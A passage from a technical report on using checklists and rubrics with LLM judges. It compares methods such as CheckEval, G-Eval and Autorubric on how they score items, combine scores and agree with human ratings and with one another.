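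There is little evidence that one source of criteria is better than the others. Zhou and Tan tried four of their five types on 100 author replies to peer reviews from ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. The Spearman correlation between the checklist score and the reviewer's rating was 0.267 for the deductive type, 0.253 for the direct one, 0.219 for the contrastive one and 0.192 for the inductive one. With only 100 replies, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

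### One call or one call per question

A developer can put all the questions into one prompt or send each separately. CheckEval puts them together, grouped by sub-dimension, and the model returns a numbered list of answers. Lee and colleagues chose this approach because it was cheaper and they saw no noticeable difference in performance when they tried both in a pilot.

Autorubric, the open-source framework described in the paper of that name, uses a separate model call for each criterion to prevent a halo effect, in which an overall impression of a text influences every answer. This may have happened with SummEval's crowd workers. When a model answers 20 questions in one output, its earlier answers can also influence its later ones.

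Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judged 1,021 texts from nine datasets, first with one call per criterion and then with one call per text. This gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, one for each judge on each dataset.

In 16 of the 27, the two approaches were equivalent, which the researchers defined as a 90% confidence interval within 5 points of zero. Another 7 were inconclusive. The remaining 4 showed a difference, with two in each direction:

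- On essays by English learners, using one call for the whole list raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1.
- On long answers to questions, it lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points.
- On replies from AI assistants, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 4.5 points.

After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the two essay results remained significant in the main test. The essay criteria use graded levels instead of yes or no. On the two datasets with only yes-or-no criteria, RiceChem and HealthBench, all six comparisons showed equivalence. These results come from much newer models than those in CheckEval's pilot and support its finding. However, each text had only about five criteria on average, while CheckEval's lists have 20 to 35 questions per dimension. Long lists may still cause problems that this comparison could not detect.

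Individual answers can differ even when accuracy is similar. Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of criteria when given the whole list. Some of this is randomness, since repeating the same whole-list prompts on a sample of texts changed 13.8% of its verdicts. The equivalent figures were 11.6% and 7.4% for Gemini, and 22.6% and 12.1% for DeepSeek. A developer who compares two versions of a system should therefore grade both the same way.

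Judging criteria in separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch think the cost rose less than the number of requests mainly because a judge has to reason about and answer every criterion either way.

### Differences between criteria

Some answers can be unreliable even when each question is sent separately. In the Autorubric paper, Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to grade chemistry students' answers from RiceChem. They made a separate call for each of the 27 criteria, with five graded examples. Overall accuracy was 81.0%, but accuracy on individual criteria ranged from 15.6% to 96.9%. The table shows four of these criteria, each based on about 30 student answers.

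| Criterion | Accuracy | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth electron feels a higher core charge | 96.9% | 0.93 |
| Elements combine to form compounds | 93.1% | 0.00 |
| Fully explains how potential energy relates to ionization energy | 65.6% | 0.32 |
| Partially explains the same relationship | 15.6% | −0.39 |

The second criterion's κ is zero because almost every student met it.

The last criterion probably fails because of its wording. The judge tended to credit partial explanations where the human grader had not. A full explanation also contains a partial one, so "yes" is a reasonable answer when the judge is given this question alone, but the human graders seem to have used "partial" only when "full" did not apply.

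Putting both criteria into one prompt might help the judge see how they relate, but in the comparison of the two approaches, a single prompt changed accuracy on RiceChem by at most 2.2 points for any judge. Rewriting the criterion as "partially but not fully explains", or replacing the pair with one three-level question, would be safer.

These results suggest that a developer should check accuracy for each criterion before deciding how to group the calls. Accuracy differed by 81 points between the best and worst criteria, while grouping changed accuracy on a dataset by at most about 6 points.

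Autorubric also requires a short explanation with every verdict, citing the part of the text that the judge relied on. The default prompt has the judge give its verdict first, so the explanation is mainly useful for finding badly worded criteria.

### From answers to a score

The simplest rule is the share of "yes" answers, which CheckEval uses. It treats every question as equally important. A weighted sum lets some questions count for more:

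score = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of question i, and aᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". ResearcherBench uses a weight of 3 for core findings, 2 for supporting points and 1 for details that are nice to have. Under a stricter rule, a text passes only if every answer is "yes".

The choice of rule can change which text scores higher. Suppose a developer writes five questions for the story about the guard. Summary A mentions the palace and the manhole cover but omits the guard's fall. Summary B includes the fall but has repetition and needless detail.

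| Question | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it report the guard's fall? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Does it say where this happened? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it mention the manhole cover? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state each fact only once? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Does it leave out needless detail? | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Share of "yes" answers** | | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **Weighted score** | | 4/7 = 0.57 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
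| **All must pass** | | Fail | Fail |

A wins on the share of "yes" answers, B wins on the weighted score, and neither passes the strict rule. The judge's answers are the same in all three cases. If most readers would prefer B, the equal weights are at fault, and a better judge model would not solve the problem. A developer could also score only the summaries that get a "yes" on the first question.

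Autorubric allows negative weights for errors. In one of its examples, a history essay can earn 30 points for causes, 30 for effects, 12 for structure and 8 for discussing Britain, and loses 15 for errors. An essay that earns all 80 points but contains an error scores (80 − 15)/80 = 0.81. Scores below zero become zero, so an essay that only discusses Britain and contains an error scores the same as a blank essay.

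### Learned weights

A developer can also estimate the weights from human ratings. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 20% of the SummEval data, using the answers to each question to predict the human score. They repeated this with five different samples.

The learned weights raised the average Spearman correlation for only 2 of the 12 judges, Gemma 2 9B (from 0.419 to 0.456) and Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.463 to 0.467). The correlation fell from 0.434 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.549 to 0.532 for Mistral Large, the best judge in the study. Lee and colleagues kept equal weights.

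Overlapping questions may be part of the reason. When two questions nearly always get the same answer, a regression cannot reliably divide the weight between them, and small changes in the sample can shift it from one to the other. This test covered one simple method on one dataset, so it does not rule out weights chosen by experts or learned more carefully. It does mean that developers should test learned weights on texts not used to fit them.

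### All-must-pass rules

An all-must-pass rule suits tasks where one failure makes the result unusable, such as a form with a missing signature. It can also measure progress very differently from an average score. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to meet expert-written criteria and tested it on 81 prompts from AdvancedIF, a set of complex instructions. The average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 26% (21 of 81) to 37% (30 of 81). Both gains are probably overstated, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best version of the model.

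The strict rule, which passes a text only if every answer is "yes", is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes than an average is. Suppose a text meets all 20 criteria, but the judge wrongly answers "no" to each one 3% of the time. The average share of "yes" answers is still 0.97. But if the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 answers are "yes" is 0.97²⁰ = 0.54, so the judge would fail almost half of such texts. A developer who needs this rule can reduce these false failures by keeping the list short or having someone check texts that fail on a single criterion.

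### Scores that use more than the yes-or-no answers

Some methods use more than the final "yes" or "no". RocketEval uses the probability the model assigns to each answer, so a "yes" with a low probability can count less than one with a high probability. G-Eval uses similar weighting, but for the overall score rather than for each question.

Other methods use the checklist only as guidance. WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, gives the judge a checklist but has it output a single score from 1 to 10. CE-Judge has the model select and answer the most important items, then give an overall verdict. This lets the judge weigh one serious error more heavily than several small strengths. But nobody can recalculate the score from the answers, so it is harder to see why one text beat another. By this report's definitions, such a judge is closer to a single-prompt judge with a detailed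 rubric.

### Combining scores across requests

When requests have checklists of different lengths, the developer must also decide how to combine their scores. One option is to score each request and average the results. InFoBench and Prosa instead pool the requirements from all requests and report the share that the system met.

Averaging the scores for each request can give a very different result from pooling all the criteria. Suppose a system meets 2 of 2 criteria for one request and 4 of 10 for another. The average of the two scores is (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70, while the pooled score is 6/12 = 0.50. Pooling gives more weight to requests with long lists. This makes sense if longer lists reflect more demanding requests, but not if the model that wrote them just tends to produce more criteria on some topics.

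### Overlapping and conflicting questions

If several questions test the same thing, a single flaw lowers the score several times. Lee and colleagues give an example from Topical-Chat in which a judge answers eight questions about whether a reply sounds natural. Four concern clarity: whether the message is clear, each sentence has a clear meaning, the reply avoids confusing jargon, and it avoids ambiguous terms. The reply in the example gets seven "yes" answers and a score of 0.88, but an unclear reply could lose half the total score for one weakness.

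Human annotators who reviewed CheckEval's lists wanted to remove another one or two questions per dimension, mostly because those questions overlapped with others. Removing them by hand left Mistral Large's average correlation on SummEval unchanged at 0.549. This suggests that a few duplicates in a list of about 25 questions do little harm, but it doesn't show the same for a list where half the questions overlap.

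A developer can find overlapping questions by comparing the answers to each pair on texts where at least one of the two answers is "no". Texts where both answers are "yes" are less useful, since two easy questions will usually both get "yes" even if they test different things. If both answers are nearly always "no" on the same texts, the developer can merge the questions.

Another solution is to average within each sub-dimension first, then average those results. Suppose a coherence checklist has 4 questions on topic, 14 on logical flow and 5 on point of view. A summary that fails every question on flow and passes the rest scores 9/23 = 0.39. If each sub-dimension counts equally, it scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Neither score is automatically correct, but with the second method, the weight of each sub-dimension doesn't depend on how many questions a model wrote for it.

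Questions can also conflict. In the RiceChem question with the "full" and "partial" criteria, the weights add up to about 9 points, but the best possible mark is about 8 because the human graders do not award both. Dividing by the total weight would give a perfect answer only 8/9, or about 0.89. The developer can catch this by grading a few excellent texts by hand, since at least one should be able to reach the maximum.

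### Questions that do not apply

A checklist question may not apply to a particular text. For example, a question about whether names are spelled correctly does not apply to a summary without names. CheckEval accepts only "yes" or "no", so the judge still has to choose one, and different judges may choose differently.

Autorubric lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer decides whether to leave that criterion out, give it zero, give partial credit or count it as a failure. Suppose a text gets 6 "yes" answers, 2 "no" answers and 2 "cannot assess" answers. Leaving out the last two gives 6/8 = 0.75, counting them as zero gives 6/10 = 0.60, and giving them half credit gives 7/10 = 0.70.

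Leaving "not applicable" answers out of the score is usually fairest when a question really does not apply. It is less suitable when the text lacks information the judge needed, because the system being evaluated would then benefit from saying less. Developers should report how often each question gets this answer, since a high rate may mean that the question belongs only on the checklists for certain requests.

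### Floor effects on poor texts

A checklist can also fail to separate poor texts from very poor ones. Lee and colleagues grouped Topical-Chat responses by human rating and compared CheckEval with G-Eval in each group. CheckEval generally correlated better with the human ratings, but it did worse on poor responses for groundedness, which is how well a response uses the fact it was given. The strict yes-or-no answers often gave these responses similarly low scores, while G-Eval's scale allowed their scores to differ more.

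CheckEval's fluency scores also correlated less with human ratings on poor summaries, but Lee and colleagues suggest a different cause. The questions followed SummEval's written definition of fluency, which includes formatting and capital letters, while the human raters seem to have cared more about readability, a mismatch that more detailed questions cannot fix.

A developer can reduce a floor effect by adding easier questions that some poor texts will pass, such as whether the response mentions the given fact at all. This conflicts with the filtering in Prosa, which removes every criterion that all 16 models pass. Those criteria don't help rank the 16 models, but a developer might need them to grade a weaker one. A filtered list therefore works best for systems similar in quality to those used for the filtering.

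### Long texts of uneven quality

A single "yes" or "no" can describe a long text poorly. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is confusing, neither answer to "Is the text clear?" is accurate. Lee and colleagues expect this problem to become more noticeable in texts two or three times as long as those they tested.

One solution is to ask the question about each section and average the answers. Another is to use levels, such as "clear throughout", "clear in most places" and "mostly unclear", but levels are harder to match exactly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The judge matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four graded criteria. It was within one level of the reference on 85% to 93% of the graded answers.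 The criteria measure different qualities, so the levels themselves may not have caused the lower match rate. For a long report, an answer that is one level off may still be more informative than a forced "yes" or "no".

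## Testing whether checklists bring scores closer to human judgement

A checklist makes a score easier to explain, but the score may be no closer to the one a person would give. Lee and colleagues tested this by running CheckEval and G-Eval with the same 12 judge models: three GPT-4 models and nine open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. On SummEval, the mean Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.48 for CheckEval. On Topical-Chat, it was 0.48 for G-Eval and 0.55 for CheckEval. (The paper's summary table lists 0.43 for G-Eval on Topical-Chat, but it seems to have swapped the Spearman and Pearson figures, since the results for individual judges average 0.48.)

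The gains varied widely between judges. The table orders them from the worst G-Eval result on SummEval to the best.

| Judge | SummEval: G-Eval | SummEval: CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval | Topical-Chat: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
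| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The first three judges account for 63% of the total gain on SummEval. The other nine gained 0.04 on average, and GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.01. On Topical-Chat, the checklist lowered the correlation for Qwen2.5 72B by 0.02 and for Mistral Small by 0.10.

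GPT-4o's baseline is oddly low. With G-Eval's prompt, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini on both datasets. On QAGS, a third dataset that covers only factual consistency, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.52. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at checking summaries, so the prompt or the settings probably didn't suit it. Lee and colleagues limited G-Eval's output to 20 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could have been cut off before giving a score. They also took only one output per text, so they had no set of scores to average.

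To test whether more computation would help G-Eval, Lee and colleagues averaged three outputs per text. The result barely changed, but they tried this only with Mistral Large on Topical-Chat, where G-Eval was already within 0.01 of CheckEval.

Some of CheckEval's gain may come from having more possible scores. A list of 26 questions can produce 27 different scores, while G-Eval's scale on SummEval has five. Finer scores seem to help Spearman's ρ more than Kendall's τ, as with G-Eval's probability weighting. CheckEval's average gain on SummEval is 0.08 in ρ but 0.05 in τ, and GPT-4 Turbo shows no gain in τ.

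SEEval, the other single-prompt baseline, averaged 0.41 on SummEval and 0.48 on Topical-Chat, about the same as G-Eval. Its Topical-Chat average is uncertain because the paper lists identical figures for Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B on every dimension, which looks like a copying error.

### Differences between dimensions

The results also depend on what the judge is grading. The next table averages the SummEval correlations over the 12 judges.

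| Dimension | G-Eval | CheckEval | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

The checklist improved relevance scores for Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, the three judges with the weakest baselines overall. It made relevance scores worse for the other nine.

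One possible reason is that a reader can point to specific flaws in coherence and fluency, such as an abrupt change of topic or an unfinished sentence. Relevance depends more on how important each point is, which CheckEval's equal weighting does not capture. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Three annotators with doctoral-level backgrounds answered CheckEval's checklist questions for 20 summaries, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with SummEval's original ratings. Checklist scores from three large open models had correlations of 0.72 or 0.73 with the annotators' scores. On this small sample, the models answered the questions much as people did, but even the human answers did not fully reproduce the original ratings. Some of the gap between CheckEval's scores and the expert ratings may therefore come from the choice of questions or from ordinary disagreement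 between two groups of raters, and a better judge model would not remove that part.

### Checklists written for each request

TICK's developers reported in 2024 that writing a checklist for each request improves an LLM judge's agreement with people. Furuhashi and colleagues retested TICK's prompt for writing checklists alongside five others. TICK's paper does not specify the examples used in its prompt, so they left them out, and the retest was not an exact replication.

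GPT-4o wrote all the checklists. Of the other five prompts, one was a plain baseline and one told GPT-4o to consider what a good answer might contain. Two made the baseline list half or one and a half times as long, and the last had GPT-4o criticise and revise its own list. Eight judges, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, then used the lists to evaluate 885 pairs of responses from LLMBar and 250 single responses from InFoBench.

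The judge answered each checklist question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and then gave its own overall verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether a checklist helps a judge decide, not a score made by adding up the answers. The prompt without a checklist asked for reasons before the verdict, which makes it a reasonable baseline.

Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that a checklist might be useful only when the judge was unsure. For each pair of responses, they ran the judge ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If seven verdicts favoured one response and three favoured the other, the disagreement was 3. They used the checklist only when the disagreement reached a threshold, which they varied from 1 to 5. For single responses, they measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ten scores.

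This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 pairwise cases, one for each combination of judge and checklist-writing prompt. All six kinds of checklist helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, five helped Qwen2.5 7B, and three helped Qwen2.5 32B. The other four judges had no significant results. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, far fewer than 20, although the six tests for each judge are not independent because they used the same pairs.

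In direct scoring, none of the 48 cases was significant. The checklists may still have had an effect, because the test had fewer responses and its human raters agreed poorly with each other. But the pattern also differed from the pairwise results. In the pairwise comparisons on LLMBar, six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist, while in direct scoring on InFoBench, every judge did worst with one of the checklists.

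No single way of writing the checklists was best overall. TICK's prompt gave the highest pairwise accuracy for Mistral Small, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but those are three of the four judges for which using checklists selectively made no significant difference. In direct scoring, TICK's prompt gave the worst results for Qwen2.5 7B.

A developer who copies this approach should choose the threshold on separate data, since trying five thresholds and keeping the best would exaggerate the gain. The runs use both orders, so strong position bias also counts as disagreement. A judge that always chose the first response would split its ten verdicts five to five.

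### Removing one question at a time

Furuhashi and colleagues then looked for the questions that brought scores closer to human ratings. They did this only with Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the eight judges. They began by measuring the effect of each whole checklist:

effect of the list = |human score − score without the list| − |human score − score with the list|

Suppose people give a response an average score of 4, while the judge gives it 2 without the checklist and 3.6 with it. The checklist reduces the error from 2 to 0.4, so its effect is 1.6. Checklists with a large positive effect counted as helpful, and those with a large negative effect as harmful.

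Next, the researchers removed one question at a time and ran the judge again. If removing a question lowers the score in the example from 3.6 to 3.2, the error grows from 0.4 to 0.8, so the question was helpful. If the score rises to 3.8, the error shrinks to 0.2, so the question was harmful.

On LLMBar, 53.5% of the questions in helpful lists were themselves helpful, and 42.0% of those in harmful lists were harmful. Most questions changed the result by less than 0.1. With effects this small, random variation between runs could easily decide which group a question falls into.

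One example that supports this reading is a task to rewrite an email requesting a day off. Several checklists included a question about whether the subject line was appropriate and relevant. The analysis classed this question as helpful in three lists and harmful in the list from TICK's prompt, although the wording was identical.

Furuhashi and colleagues also read the questions that did the most harm and judged about 87% of them to be reasonable. Of these, 77% overlapped with criteria that people had written. The researchers suggest that inconsistent human ratings may be part of the problem. Better scores on a few texts without a sensible question are not enough reason for a developer to delete it.

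### Essays and instruction-following

Huynh and colleagues compared holistic and analytic rubrics more directly. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B grade student essays and InFoBench responses. For InFoBench, the analytic rubric was a list of yes-or-no questions specific to each instruction. The table shows Kendall's τ between the models' scores and the human ratings.

| InFoBench prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
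|---|---|---|
| Holistic, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Holistic, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Analytic, all questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Analytic, one call per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Analytic, one call per question, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The holistic prompts did better with both judges. When a judge received all the questions at once, it strongly tended to answer "yes", which probably explains the very low figures in the third row. The newer judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested did not do worse on yes-or-no criteria, so this may be a weakness of older models.

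The holistic rows compare the judge's overall scores with people's overall scores, while the analytic rows compare its analytic answers with people's analytic answers. Yes-or-no labels also produce many ties, which can lower τ. The table therefore shows that splitting the task did not make the judge more reliable at each part, but it does not directly show which approach better predicts an overall human score.

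The essay results were mixed. Each of the three essay tasks had a holistic rubric and four or five separate criteria, such as organisation and word choice. On the first task, GPT-4o's τ was 0.437 with the original holistic rubric and between 0.472 and 0.554 on the separate criteria, using separate calls, examples and extra context. On the second, τ was 0.695 with the holistic rubric and between 0.639 and 0.698 on the criteria. On the third, it was 0.629 with the holistic rubric and between 0.546 and 0.676 on the criteria.

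Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helped on the first task because its holistic rubric was unusually complex. Llama's results don't fit this explanation well, since its τ on the same task was 0.576 with the holistic rubric and no higher than 0.552 on any criterion with the improved analytic prompts.

For each type of rater, the researchers also compared holistic scores with analytic scores. For essays, they used a strict rule called Pareto dominance, under which essay A beats essay B only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If A scores 5, 5, 5 and 2 and B scores 3 on all four, neither wins, even though A has the higher average.

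This rule avoids choosing weights, but it leaves some pairs undecided when a holistic score would pick a winner. It can therefore make the two kinds of rubric appear to agree less than they would with a weighted average. Huynh and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound.

The strict rule does not explain the InFoBench results, because Huynh and colleagues compared those responses by the share of "yes" answers. It also does not affect the essay figures above, which compare scores on one criterion at a time. For InFoBench, they suspect the opposite kind of problem, that a simple share ignores how much each requirement matters to the overall score.

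### Checklists that are too strict

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that additional questions can move newer judges' verdicts away from human labels. Its experiment used two datasets in which people had marked each text as acceptable or flawed. SummEdits contains summaries, some of which are inconsistent with their source. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries based on supplied passages, and some of them include statements the passages don't support.

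Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a ranked list of ten general questions for each dataset. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the texts with no list or with the first 3, 6 or 10 questions. A text passed only if every answer was "yes". The last column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates before it.

| Dataset and prompt | Acceptable texts passed | Flawed texts caught | Balanced accuracy |
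|---|---|---|---|
| SummEdits, no list | 91.1% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| SummEdits, 3 questions | 86.3% | 77.4% | 81.9% |
| SummEdits, 6 questions | 79.5% | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| SummEdits, 10 questions | 76.7% | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| RAGTruth, no list | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| RAGTruth, 3 questions | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| RAGTruth, 6 questions | 55.6% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| RAGTruth, 10 questions | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68.1% |

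On SummEdits, the judge caught more flawed summaries with longer lists but rejected more good ones. On RAGTruth, three questions worked slightly better than none, but with ten the judge rejected most of the acceptable texts. One of the ten asked whether the response avoided conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported. About half of the 40 acceptable answers in the question-answering part failed this question. Answering from several passages often requires a small inference, and the human annotators had accepted such inferences.

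The rule for combining answers made this worse. When Sonnet read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the acceptable texts, compared with 41.2% when its separate answers were combined. With a single verdict, it could treat a borderline inference as a minor fault.

Human labels also helped. Asgari and colleagues showed 48 labelled responses and the judge's mistakes to Opus and had it revise the list. On the remaining RAGTruth responses, the share of acceptable texts that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of flawed texts caught fell only from 91.1% to 89.3%. The revised list's pass rate for acceptable texts was still below the 80.6% that the prompt without a list achieved on the whole dataset.

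### Missing information

A judge can also split an answer into claims and check each one against a reference, a method common in fact-checking. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared this method with a holistic rubric that named correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. The two prompts had similar amounts of instruction and included the same question, answer and reference. The judge labelled each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

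Zhang also tested splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one. The table shows accuracy on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers.

| Judge | Split the answer | Holistic rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85.00% | 97.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50% | 81.00% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50% | 72.00% | 93.25% |
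| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00% | 69.75% | 86.75% |

The holistic rubric beat splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points for all four judges. Splitting the reference beat the holistic rubric by 12.5 to 21.25 points but used about 28% more tokens.

A list of an answer's claims omits whatever the answer omits. In one example, the reference gives the dates when the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution passed and when the states ratified it, while the answer gives only the ratification date. Splitting the answer produces one claim, which is true, so the judge may label the answer as fully supported. If the reference is split instead, passage becomes a separate claim, and the judge can detect that the answer doesn't cover it. A summary of the Queen's Guard story that omits the fall but makes no false statements would lead to the same result.

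The results for partial answers fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of them correctly when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Unlike the holistic prompt, the main answer-splitting prompt did not mention completeness, which could account for part of the gap. But in a smaller test with Opus, an answer-splitting prompt that asked about completeness still reached only 78%, while three versions of the holistic prompt reached 88% to 94%.

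On QAMPARI, where questions have long lists of answers, the holistic rubric again beat splitting the answer, by 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the answer beat the holistic rubric by 0.5 to 3.25 points, and the difference was significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet.

These labels came from how Zhang constructed the answers, not from human raters. Zhang created the partial answers by keeping half of the correct ones, which favours a method that looks for omissions. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers personally, and found nine of the partial ASQA answers acceptable because what they said was correct. Against these 60 labels, splitting the answer judged one or two more answers correctly than the holistic rubric with each judge, and splitting the reference came last. The best method therefore depends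 on whether the people who use the scores care about omissions.

### Task, judge and baseline prompt

The evidence for checklists is strongest where the criteria are specific and the questions cover what a good answer must contain. Those questions can come from a reference answer. *Thomson* (2026) describes DeCE, a judge that derives separate criteria from the reference answer to each question. Its developers compared it with four legal experts. They report that a plain pointwise judge had a correlation of 0.35 with the experts, and that DeCE closed most of the gap between that judge and human agreement. The evidence is weaker where quality depends on balancing strengths and flaws, as with relevance in SummEval, or where the questions forbid something that people accept.

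Model size is a poor guide to whether a checklist will help. In CheckEval's tests, GPT-4o gained more than GPT-4o-mini on both datasets, while Qwen2.5 7B gained almost nothing on SummEval. In Furuhashi and colleagues' pairwise tests, selective checklists helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B but did not significantly help Llama 3.1 8B. Low agreement between the existing prompt's scores and human judgement is a better sign of room for improvement, although a better single prompt might raise agreement as much as a checklist would.

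How well a checklist compares with a single prompt depends heavily on the quality of the prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that checklists consistently outperform scalar reward models, which are trained to give one quality score. This evidence does not show that a checklist beats a prompt containing the same requirements.

Asgari and colleagues compared a checklist with the same requirements written as a paragraph, using 72 synthetic reports about cloud security. Without a rubric, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted security problem, because the prompt had no instruction to check for completeness. With six human-written questions for each scenario, it caught every flawed report and still passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With the requirements written as a paragraph, it again caught every flawed report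 and passed 97.9% of the correct ones, so the improvement came from the requirements and not from the checklist format.

Han and Kim found something similar with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They rewrote the original rating instructions for each dimension as a list of three to six criteria, but still asked for one overall score. On SummEval, Kendall's τ with the experts was 0.501 for the original instructions, 0.480 for the list and 0.506 for G-Eval's prompts. The difference between the list and the original was not statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the original instructions and the list both had a Spearman correlation of 0.730.

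## Testing whether checklists make judges agree with one another

If two judge models score the same text differently, a benchmark result depends on which judge the developer chose. Lee and colleagues' main claim for CheckEval is that its checklist reduces this disagreement, raising average agreement between judge models by 0.45. They calculated both Krippendorff's α and Fleiss' κ, and the gain is much smaller in κ. The table lists α and κ separately for G-Eval but in one column for CheckEval, where they are equal to two decimal places.

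| Judges | SummEval: G-Eval α | SummEval: G-Eval κ | SummEval: CheckEval | Topical-Chat: G-Eval α | Topical-Chat: G-Eval κ | Topical-Chat: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Three medium open models | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Three small open models | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
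| Three GPT models | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Three closest to human ratings | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The 0.45 figure matches the average gain in α over the six rows and two datasets. The corresponding average gain in κ is 0.23. Across all 12 judges, κ rises from 0.19 to 0.48 on SummEval but only from 0.34 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat, where the GPT models gain 0.04 and the small models 0.01. SEEval, the other single-prompt baseline, reaches a κ of 0.61 with the large models on Topical-Chat, close to CheckEval's 0.67.

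### Why G-Eval's α is suspect

For the large models on Topical-Chat, G-Eval has an α of 0.01 and a κ of 0.51. The two coefficients should nearly coincide when every judge labels every text and the labels have no order. In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for R judges answering yes or no on N texts:

α = κ + (1 − κ)/(N × R)

The same algebra works for unordered scales with more than two values. With 360 responses and three judges, when κ is 0.51, α is only 0.0005 higher.

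The large models' α for groundedness on Topical-Chat is 0.003, while their κ is 0.73. Treating scores as ordered can make α differ more from κ, but it does not explain this gap. G-Eval grades groundedness as 0 or 1, and order makes no difference when there are only two scores.

Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that the data table's rows and columns were swapped, so the calculation treated texts as raters and judges as items. α would then usually be close to zero, however well the judges agreed, and would rise if some judges were stricter than others. That would fit the medium models' fluency scores on SummEval, where α is 0.10 but κ is −0.15. Whatever the cause, κ is the safer figure for comparing the two methods.

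### Agreement on answers and agreement on scores

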